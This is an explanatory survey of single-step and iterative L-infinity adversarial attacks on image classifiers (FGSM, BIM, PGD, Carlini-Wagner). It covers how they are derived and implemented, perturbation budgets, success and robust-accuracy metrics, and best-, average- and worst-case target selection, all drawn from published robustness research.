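# Single-step and iterative L-infinity attacks on image classifiers: success, distortion and worst-case reliability

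## Adversarial images, the L-infinity limit and what is measured

An adversarial image is a picture altered, usually very slightly, so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Christian Szegedy and colleagues pointed out this weakness of deep neural networks in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that exploiting it takes little computation. Its single-step method raised the error rate of a simple digit classifier to 99.9%.

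Researchers run such attacks partly to learn whether a system would withstand a real attacker, and partly to search directly for rare failures that random testing is likely to miss. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

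### From pixels to a loss and its gradient

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers: one for each pixel of a grey picture, three (red, green and blue) for each pixel of a colour picture. From that list the network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

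The predicted label is the class with the largest pᵢ. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is cat.

A loss function measures how badly that output fits a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives that label. In the example, it is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 1.41 if it shows a dog.

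During training, an optimiser computes how the loss changes with each network weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the pixels, which gives a gradient with one entry per pixel value. If an entry is −2, lowering that pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. This estimate is approximate because the gradient describes the loss only near the current image, and the loss may behave quite differently further away.

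Tiny changes to pixel values can do a lot of damage because they add up across an image. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with a weighted sum of n pixel values whose weights have average size m. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. When m is 0.01, moving each value by 0.01 shifts the sum by about 0.08 for a small digit image with 784 values and about 27 for a colour photograph with 268,203 values.

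### The L-infinity distance and the customary budgets

The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it as

‖x − x′‖∞ = max(|x₁ − x′₁|, …, |xₙ − x′ₙ|)

Suppose an image has three grey pixels with values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Changing them to 0.23, 0.48 and 0.90 gives differences of 0.03, 0.02 and 0, so the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference, is 0.03. Changing them to 0.23, 0.53 and 0.87 moves all three pixels by 0.03, and the distance is still 0.03. Changing only the last pixel, to 0.86, gives a distance of 0.04. This last version is the furthest from the original, even though two of its three pixels are unchanged.

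The attacker's budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest L-infinity distance allowed. The attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε, provided each value stays between 0 and 1.

Image files normally store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers often write budgets as fractions of 255. On the 0 to 1 scale, 8/255 is about 0.031 and 4/255 is about 0.016. A budget is not usable without its scale, and papers use scales inconsistently. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives one budget as 0.3, on the 0 to 1 scale, and another as 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a photograph of a panda with a budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image only after the network's own conversion of pixels to real numbers. On the 0 to 1 scale, that step is 1/255, or about 0.0039.

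Most published results use three datasets. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in 10 classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, also in 10 classes. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and its standard classification task has 1,000 classes. Networks receive these photographs at a fixed size, commonly 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels.

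| Dataset | Numbers per image | Customary budget | On the 0 to 1 scale | On the 0 to 255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 8 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 at 224 by 224 | 4/255 | 0.016 | 4 |

Mądry and colleagues used the first two budgets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind.

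The L-infinity limit can be roughly ten times larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10 because MNIST pixels record little more than whether there is ink. Goodfellow and colleagues note that people can easily read the digits after changes of 0.25. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues say that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which is possible only if the attack in that paper was too weak.

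### An imperfect measure of what people notice

The customary budgets assume that a change of that size leaves the true label the same, as Croce and colleagues state, and this mostly holds. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a strong model at 8/255. From this small study, they estimate that people reach only about 90% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, because roughly one image in ten no longer fits its original label. A model that scored 100% at this budget would therefore be assigning some labels that people reject.

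The L-infinity distance is a poorer guide to whether people notice the change. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to pick out altered photographs of birds. Participants spotted more than 80% of those altered at 8/255 and most of those at 4/255, but did poorly below that. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a smaller study of face photographs, in which volunteers failed to identify the altered picture 65% of the time at 4/255 and 12% at 16/255.

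Changes at the same L-infinity distance can also differ greatly in how visible they are. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) let people increase a change until they could just see it. On one photograph of a cat, the median just-visible change was 35 out of 255 when it filled an 8-by-12-pixel rectangle and 12 when it filled a 101-by-101-pixel square. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks at the same budget of 16 and found that people flagged 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another.

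A change within 8/255 can therefore still be visible. Researchers still use this limit because it is exact and easy to check. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems right, but passing the test is weak evidence that a model can handle shifted, rotated or repainted images.

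### What the attacker knows and wants

A robustness figure is meaningful only with a threat model, which states the attacker's knowledge, goal and permitted changes. White-box access means that the attacker knows the whole model, including its architecture and weights, and can therefore compute gradients. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues treat this as the proper default, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. *VoteAlign* (2026), a study of how to detect adversarial images, assumes white-box access to the classifier, counts any wrong label as a success, and limits the L-infinity distance to at most 3/255 on pixels between 0 and 1.

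An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the label, so Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong label, the hardest, and one chosen at random.

Attacks also differ in what they optimise. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and tries to do the most damage within it, usually by making the loss as large as possible. FGSM, the standard single-step attack, is of this kind, and so are its iterative relatives BIM and PGD. A minimum-norm attack has no preset ε and looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label:

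minimise ‖δ‖∞ such that the label of x + δ is wrong and x + δ is a valid image

One can convert a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack by running it at several budgets to find the smallest at which it succeeds. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) did this for each image to compare the two kinds of attack on equal terms.

### Success rate, distortion and robust accuracy

The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack reaches its goal. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Both should be reported with the perturbation budget. For untargeted attacks, both depend on the number of successful attacks, but their denominators can differ because the attacked images may not include every test image.

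Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack at 8/255 makes it misclassify 45 of those 90. Robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% if the attack starts only from the 90 correctly classified images. It is 55% under the convention of Cinà and colleagues, who define robust accuracy as one minus the success rate, so an image the model already gets wrong counts as a success at distance zero. Both conventions are valid, but success rates computed under one are not directly comparable with those computed under the other.

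Mean distortion is the average distance between the adversarial images an attack found and their originals. It is the natural summary for a minimum-norm attack, which should always find an adversarial image if its search has no upper limit. When an attack can fail, authors often average over only the successes, which can make the figure badly misleading.

Mean distortion should be reported with the success rate, because it is averaged only over the images an attack breaks and can make a weaker attack look better. If an attack breaks three images at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, its mean distortion is 0.03. A weaker attack that breaks only the first image, also at 0.01, has a mean distortion of 0.01. The median distance over all images, with failures counted as infinitely far, avoids this problem because it is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

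### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The true robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change of size ε or less. There are too many such changes to test them all, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) even for networks with a single layer.

An attack tries only a small selection of the possible changes to an image. If one works, the image is not robust at that budget. If none works, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed a change that works. Measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true value. Similarly, the distance that a minimum-norm attack returns is at least as large as the true minimum, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

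Testing with a weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attacks, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Their MNIST network, at a budget of 0.3, had an accuracy of 95.6% against FGSM and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starting points. Testing the CIFAR-10 network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points, since 45.8% is itself only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

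Certified methods give a lower bound on true robust accuracy by proving that no change within the budget can alter an image's label. Croce and colleagues leave such bounds out of their leaderboard because the bounds are often far below the true figure, especially for models that were not trained to be certified.

The upper bound holds only if the adversarial images lie within the budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack whose images exceeded it. A team had reported reducing the accuracy of a defence that Fort co-authored to near zero at 8/255. Their code ran the attack in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The distance from the original image was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and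 it could reach 160/255.

The attacking team confirmed the error. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. He tested a stronger version of the defence than the one the team had attacked, so comparing the two figures does not isolate the effect of the bug. One line of code would have caught the bug by checking the largest difference between each finished adversarial image and its original against ε.

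## How to run a single-step and an iterative attack

A single-step attack treats the loss as a linear function of the pixels and takes the best step under that approximation. An iterative attack takes a much smaller step of the same kind, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and repeats.

### Deriving FGSM

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and δ for the change the attacker makes. Close to the original image x,

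L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by treating this approximation as exact over the whole budget. The attacker then wants the largest possible sum, with every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The limit on one pixel does not depend on the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way, the term adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The best change is therefore

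δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient, written ‖g‖₁.

A pixel with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 10. Moving the first pixel adds only a little to the loss, but the L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving it doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

To run an untargeted FGSM attack on an image x with true label y:

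1. Run the model on x and compute the loss L(x, y).
2. Compute g, the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, in one backward pass through the network.
3. Set x′ = x + ε · sign(g).
4. Clip every value of x′ to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Classify x′. The attack has succeeded if the label is wrong.

The last step is necessary because none of these methods guarantees a misclassified image (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*).

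A targeted attack uses the loss for the target label t and moves the other way, because the attacker now wants that loss to fall:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

In the earlier example of a cat picture, an untargeted attacker tries to raise the loss for "cat" from 0.41, and an attacker with the target "dog" tries to lower the loss for "dog" from 1.41. Carlini and Wagner give only the targeted form, so their formula has a minus sign where Goodfellow's has a plus. Using the wrong sign usually makes the model more confident in the correct label, so the attack fails and the model can look robust.

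### A classifier on which one step is optimal

Logistic regression is a two-class classifier that computes a weighted sum of the pixels and chooses a class by its sign. Take an image with four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Value after FGSM at ε = 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

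The original score is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.7, so the classifier correctly predicts the positive class. To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score by lowering the pixels with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. At a budget of 0.12, the new score is 0.96 − 0.42 + 0.34 − 0.96 = −0.08, so the classifier predicts the wrong class.

The absolute values of the weights add up to 6.5, so a budget of ε can lower the score by at most 6.5ε. To bring it from 0.7 to zero, the attacker needs ε = 0.7/6.5, or about 0.108. No attack can change the label at a smaller budget, and FGSM succeeds at any larger one.

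Changing the pixels in proportion to the gradient, instead of by its sign, lowers the score less. If the largest change is again 0.12, the four pixels change by 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.12. The score falls only to 0.13, and the classifier is still right. Random noise lowers the score even less on average, because its positive and negative effects tend to cancel.

For a score s and a positive true class, the loss in this example is ln(1 + exp(−s)), which is nonlinear in s. But the loss always rises as s falls, and s is linear in the pixels, so the change that lowers s the most also raises the loss the most. Here the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.73, slightly above the 0.66 that the linear approximation predicts.

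Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images attacked with a budget of 0.25. Since FGSM is exact for this model, 99% is its worst-case error rate at that budget.

This guarantee no longer holds with more than two classes, even if every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. The best change for getting a cat classified as a dog may differ from the best change for getting it classified as a horse. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss mixes the two, with more weight on the class to which the model assigns a higher probability, so its sign may not be the best choice for either. Deep networks add another problem because their gradients can change direction within the budget.

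### BIM: small steps with clipping

Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM as a direct extension of FGSM. The attacker chooses a step size α, smaller than ε, and applies

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

In full:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, using the true label.
3. Add α to every pixel value with a positive gradient and subtract α from every one with a negative gradient.
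4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of its value in the original image and within the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps, then classify the result.

A targeted attack uses the loss for the target label in step 2 and reverses the directions in step 3. BIM with a single step and α = ε is the same as FGSM, so comparing their outputs is a quick way to test an implementation.

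Kurakin and colleagues worked on the 0 to 255 scale and set α to 1. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps when ε is 8 and 20 when ε is 16. They chose this rule by judgement, to let pixels reach the edge of the ε budget while keeping the computation manageable.

At a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at 100 may take any value from 92 to 108. If its gradient is positive at all ten steps, it reaches 108 after eight steps and clipping holds it there. If its gradient is positive for the first three steps and negative for the other seven, it rises to 103 and then falls to 96. FGSM would move it straight to 108, because it uses only the first gradient. A pixel that starts at 250 can rise only to 255, although the budget alone would allow 258.

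Step 4 must measure the change from the original image. Carlini and Wagner describe the iterative method correctly in words, but the formula they print next starts from an all-black image and clips each step instead of the total change. Each step is already smaller than ε, so this clipping has no effect, and 20 steps of 1/256 could move a pixel by 20/256 even though the budget is 8/255. Fort found the same kind of bug in working attack code. Anyone implementing BIM should use Kurakin's formula.

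### PGD: a random start

PGD as Mądry and colleagues use it differs from BIM only in where it begins:

1. Add to each pixel value a random number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Apply steps 2 to 5 of BIM, still clipping to within ε of the original image.

PGD uses a projection, which moves the image to the nearest allowed one. Under an L-infinity limit, each pixel has its own allowed interval, so the projection moves every pixel outside its interval to the closest end, exactly as Kurakin's clipping does in BIM. Carlini and colleagues consider BIM and PGD so similar that running both adds little to an evaluation.

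Papers use these names inconsistently. Mądry and colleagues use "PGD" for the iterative method with or without a random start. Carlini and Wagner use "projected gradient descent" for ordinary gradient descent that clips pixels to the range from 0 to 1, with no budget. A reader comparing results should therefore check each attack's starting point, clipping and step rule.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 at a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with pixels on a 0 to 255 scale, they took 7 steps of 2 at a budget of 8, and 20 steps of the same size for their hardest test. They preferred sign steps to raw gradient steps because they make the step size α easier to choose. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α, regardless of the gradient's size.

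Gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss, although a more distant image might have a higher one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different places, but for any one image the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This supports using PGD as a standard attack, since one run usually does about as well as another. They acknowledge that there may still be isolated maxima that gradient ascent rarely reaches. Other choices of loss and step size can also find adversarial images that this version misses.

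### Searching for the smallest budget that works

Running FGSM, BIM or PGD at several budgets and keeping the smallest one that succeeds makes it a minimum-norm attack. Carlini and Wagner did this with FGSM and BIM when comparing them with their own attack, and fixed BIM's step size α at 1/256. They counted an attack as a failure if no budget produced the target label.

Cinà and colleagues used a procedure that works for any fixed-budget attack:

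1. Run the attack at ε = 1/255.
2. If it fails, double ε. If it succeeds, halve ε. Continue until one budget has failed and a larger one has succeeded.
3. Try the midpoint between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that succeeded, and replace one of the two according to the result.
4. Repeat step 3 until the allowed number of trials runs out, then return the smallest successful budget.

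Suppose an attack succeeds on an image at any budget above 5.3/255. In units of 1/255, it fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. It then succeeds at 6, fails at 5, succeeds at 5.5, fails at 5.25, and succeeds at 5.375 and 5.3125. After these ten trials, the number that Cinà and colleagues allowed, the smallest successful budget found is 5.3125/255.

That answer is too precise for an image file, which stores only whole numbers. An FGSM image made at 5.3125/255 becomes the 5/255 image after rounding, and the attack failed at 5/255. The smallest budget that works on a stored image is therefore 6/255. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely matters for FGSM at a budget of 0.1 but matters for attacks that make much smaller changes. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier still assigns the target label to the rounded image.

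For FGSM, the search needs only one gradient, because the gradient g at the original image x does not depend on ε. The attacker can compute g once and then classify x + ε · sign(g) for each trial value of ε. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a software library of attacks, implemented FGSM this way. BIM and PGD usually have to start again for each ε, because clipping at a different limit changes the images at which they compute later gradients.

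Halving the interval also assumes that an attack that works at one budget works at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, but it can be false for a single-step attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked an ordinary ImageNet model with one step towards the model's least likely label. The model classified 27.2% of the attacked images correctly at a budget of 8 and 29.5% at a budget of 16. So at least 2.3% of the 50,000 images, about 1,150, were misclassified at 8 but classified correctly at 16. For FGSM, trying every whole-number budget in turn is safer, and each trial takes only one forward pass.

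Newer minimum-norm attacks avoid the outer search. The attack in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) adjusts ε during a single run. According to *HO-FMN* (2024), it starts with no limit, then alternates between reducing ε for as long as the current image fools the model and updating the image to look for a wrong label within the current ε.

### Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack

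Carlini and Wagner designed a targeted attack that looks for the smallest change directly. They measure how far an image is from the target label by comparing logits:

f(x′) = max(0, largest logit among the other classes − logit of the target)

If the logits for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0, and the target is dog, then f is 1. It falls to zero once the dog logit is at least as large as the others.

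The obvious approach is to minimise the distance and f together:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ + c · f(x + δ)

Here c is a positive number that sets how much weight the target label gets. Carlini and Wagner tried this and got very poor results, because the distance term depends only on the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term reduces the first change but doesn't affect the second, which f may still be increasing. After one step the changes might be 0.49 and 0.51. The distance term then acts only on the second pixel, and the next step may undo the last one. The two pixels keep alternating as the one with the largest change, and the distance stays near 0.5.

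To prevent this, they penalise every change larger than a threshold τ (tau):

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ)

With τ at 0.45, the changes of 0.50 and 0.49 both incur a penalty, and both shrink. The formula in their paper uses δᵢ rather than |δᵢ|, but an implementation needs the absolute value. Otherwise, a pixel could darken by any amount without penalty.

The attack runs as follows:

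1. Set τ to 1 and c to a very small value.
2. Minimise the expression above by gradient descent.
3. If the result does not have the target label, double c and repeat step 2. Give up if c passes a fixed limit.
4. If the result has the target label and every change is smaller than τ, save it, multiply τ by 0.9 and return to step 2, starting from the saved result.
5. If some change is still τ or larger, stop and return the last saved image.

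Starting each round from the previous solution saves a lot of computation, because τ takes 33 reductions to fall from 1 to below 8/255.

BIM keeps pixels valid by clipping them. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimise w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. This lets them use Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients and can be disturbed by clipping. At the end they round to whole pixel levels. If rounding makes the attack fail, they adjust one pixel at a time until it works again, and this repair never failed in their experiments.

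### What each attack costs

Most of an attack's computation goes into running the network forwards, to get the output, and backwards, to get a gradient. Cinà and colleagues counted both kinds of pass on CIFAR-10 models, including those used to search for the smallest budget, and stopped every attack at 2,000 passes in total.

| Attack | Gradients at one fixed budget | Forward passes with search | Backward passes with search |
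|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| BIM | 10 (Kurakin and colleagues, budget of 8) | 999 | 989 |
| PGD | 7 to 100 per starting point (Mądry and colleagues) | 1,000 | 990 |
| Carlini and Wagner | has no fixed budget | 1,321 | 640 |

FGSM needed 20 backward passes in this test rather than one, because the benchmark reran the attack for each budget it tried. BIM and PGD can take about 100 steps per trial when ten trials share a limit of 2,000 passes.

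Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L-infinity attack is about ten times slower than the iterative sign method. Cinà and colleagues measured a roughly similar gap, with about 2,300 seconds for an implementation of that attack and about 280 for one of PGD. Implementations of the Carlini and Wagner attack were also among the five weakest L-infinity attacks in their benchmark. That ranking is weak evidence about the original method, because most implementations take 10,000 steps for each value of c by default, and Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search into 2,000 passes.

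The amount of computation matters most when an attack must run many times, such as when a developer generates new adversarial images at every training step, and much less in a robustness test. Carlini and Wagner report that none of the attacks they compared took more than a few minutes per image, and Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They add that FGSM was meant to demonstrate how linear neural networks are and was never intended as a strong test of robustness.

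## Choosing the target class: best, average and worst case

Carlini and Wagner report the results of each targeted attack in three ways:

- Best case: attack the image once for every wrong label and report the easiest one.
- Average case: attack the image for one wrong label, drawn at random with equal chances.
- Worst case: attack the image once for every wrong label and report the hardest one.

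Suppose the only wrong labels for a cat picture are dog, horse and truck, and the smallest changes that produce them are 0.010, 0.018 and 0.030. The best-case distance is 0.010 and the worst-case distance is 0.030. In the average case, the target is drawn at random from the three, so the mean distance is about 0.019. At a fixed budget of 0.02, a perfect attack can reach dog and horse but not truck, so it succeeds in the best case, fails in the worst case, and succeeds two times out of three in the average case.

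Drawing the target class at random makes average-case figures noisy. On 1,000 images with a true success rate of 42%, chance alone can easily move the measured rate by three percentage points in either direction. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021), which tests images made on one model against another, reports that results fluctuate a lot under random targets, because a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane. On a dataset with 10 classes, computing the best and worst cases already produces all nine results for each image, and averaging them removes the noise from the draw.

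### Worst for the attacker or worst for the model

"Best" and "worst" here take the attacker's point of view. Write d(t) for the smallest L-infinity change that gives an image the wrong label t. Then

best case = the smallest d(t) over all wrong labels t

worst case = the largest d(t) over all wrong labels t

The attacker's best case is the target class with the smallest d(t). That d(t) is also the smallest change that causes any error, so it determines whether the model is robust to worst-case changes to that image within a given budget.

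In most writing on robustness, the worst case is the one where the model does worst. For example, one definition that Carlini and colleagues give uses the worst-case loss, the highest loss that any change within the budget can cause. Scionis and colleagues use "worst-case" for a robustness estimate that takes, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack in a pool finds. In Carlini and Wagner's tables, however, the worst case is the one where the attack does worst.

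Confusing these meanings can reverse a conclusion. In Carlini and Wagner's sense, a worst-case success rate of 0% means that, for each image, the attack failed to produce at least one of the nine wrong labels. It might still have produced the other eight for every image, so the 0% rate does not show that the model is robust.

### The best case and the untargeted attack

A perfect untargeted attack would find the same smallest change as a perfect best-case attack. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate alternative to targeting every wrong label and keeping the closest result. According to Carlini and colleagues, one reason for the difference is that lowering the model's confidence in the correct label and raising its confidence in a particular wrong one can lead to different images.

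An untargeted attack can also settle on a class that takes a larger change to reach than another class would. In an example from Pintor, most of the untargeted attacks tested turned a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship into an airplane, while Pintor's own attack turned it into a dog with a much smaller change.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use an image with one pixel and three possible labels to show how an untargeted attack can fail. Within the budget, brightening the pixel brings the second label closer to winning but never makes it win, while darkening the pixel eventually makes the third label win. An untargeted attack that starts on the bright side keeps brightening the pixel because each step raises the loss, so it ends at an image that the model still classifies correctly. If half of all random starting points lie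 on each side, the attack succeeds 50% of the time with one run and 75% of the time with two. With two targeted runs, one for each wrong label, it always succeeds.

In a test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, untargeted PGD with two random starts found an adversarial change for 96.2% of the inputs where one existed. This fell to 92.4% when only one of the two wrong labels could be reached. Attacking each wrong label in turn never failed, and provably cannot fail on a linear model. The disadvantage of untargeted attacks grows as fewer wrong labels can be reached, so it should matter most for robust models.

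The MultiTargeted attack from Gowal and colleagues aims PGD at each wrong label in turn but counts any wrong label as a success. It therefore estimates the best case, even though each run has a target. On a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, at a budget of 8/255, it reduced accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for ordinary PGD using the same number of gradients. On the same group's MNIST model, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST model being far from linear around each image, which makes many starting points more useful than many targets.

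These differences are small because both attacks were thorough, with 180,000 gradient steps per CIFAR-10 image. Neither attack is better on every image, so it is still worth running both and keeping the better result for each.

### Sampling targets on ImageNet

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, computing the best and worst cases takes nine attacks per image. On ImageNet it takes 999, so researchers attack only some of the labels.

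Carlini and Wagner write that they approximated the best and worst cases with 100 randomly chosen target labels. Such a sample includes the easiest label only about 10% of the time. On average, the easiest label in the sample is about the tenth easiest overall, and the hardest is about the tenth hardest. Sampling therefore tends to make the best case look harder than it is and the worst case look easier than it is.

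Testing only a random sample of target labels can cause large errors in best-case and worst-case success rates when those rates depend on a few labels. Suppose an attack can reach only five of the 999 wrong labels for each image. Its true best-case success rate is 100%, but a random sample of 100 wrong labels misses all five about 59% of the time, so the measured rate would be about 41%. If the attack can instead reach every wrong label except five, its true worst-case rate is 0%, but the measured rate would be about 59%.

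The column headings in Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results, "Untargeted", "Average Case" and "Least Likely", do not match this description. The safest reading is that the first and last columns report untargeted and least-likely-class attacks, not the best and worst cases from a 100-label sample.

The least likely label is the one the model gives the lowest probability on the original image. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it as a target to produce more interesting mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. It is usually very different from the true label, as an airplane is from a dog. Choosing it takes only one forward pass, but it is not guaranteed to be the hardest label to reach.

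A label's probability is an imperfect guide to its difficulty because it reflects only how far behind the label is, and not how quickly an attacker can close the gap. For a linear model, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the smallest L-infinity change that makes label t overtake the correct label y is

d(t) = (logit of y − logit of t) / ‖gradient of that gap‖₁

In the earlier example, the logits for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the gradient of the gap between cat and dog has an L1 norm of 20, and the gradient of the gap between cat and horse has an L1 norm of 80. The attacker then needs a change of 1/20, or 0.05, to reach dog but only 2/80, or 0.025, to reach horse, so horse is the easier target even though it is the less likely label.

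Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, use a ratio of this kind to choose targets for neural networks. They compare their method with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks whose targeted parts try only the nine most likely wrong labels. They show two ImageNet photographs on which AutoAttack failed but a targeted attack succeeded, one aimed at the label the model ranked 18th and the other at the label it ranked 52nd.

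Such images are rare in the tests. On five robust ImageNet models, the new choice of targets lowered measured robust accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points compared with AutoAttack. Nine well-chosen labels therefore seem to be enough to estimate the best case on models like these. No similar evidence supports using a random sample of labels, and neither shortcut helps with the worst case.

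*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) gives some evidence that probability is still a useful rough guide to how hard a label is to reach. Its attack queries an ImageNet model without seeing its gradients. On 100 images, it always reached the second most likely label, with an average of 1.02 queries, and reached the least likely label 97% of the time, with an average of 2.20.

### Nine attempts at the same image

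The best and worst cases can make the same attack look perfect or useless. To see why, suppose an attack reaches each of nine wrong labels with the same probability p, independently of the others. It fails in the best case only if all nine attempts fail, and succeeds in the worst case only if all nine succeed:

best-case success rate = 1 − (1 − p)⁹

worst-case success rate = p⁹

| Average case (p) | Best case | Worst case |
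|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.3% | less than 0.01% |
| 42% | 99.3% | 0.04% |
| 51% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 90% | more than 99.9% | 38.7% |
| 99% | more than 99.9% | 91.4% |

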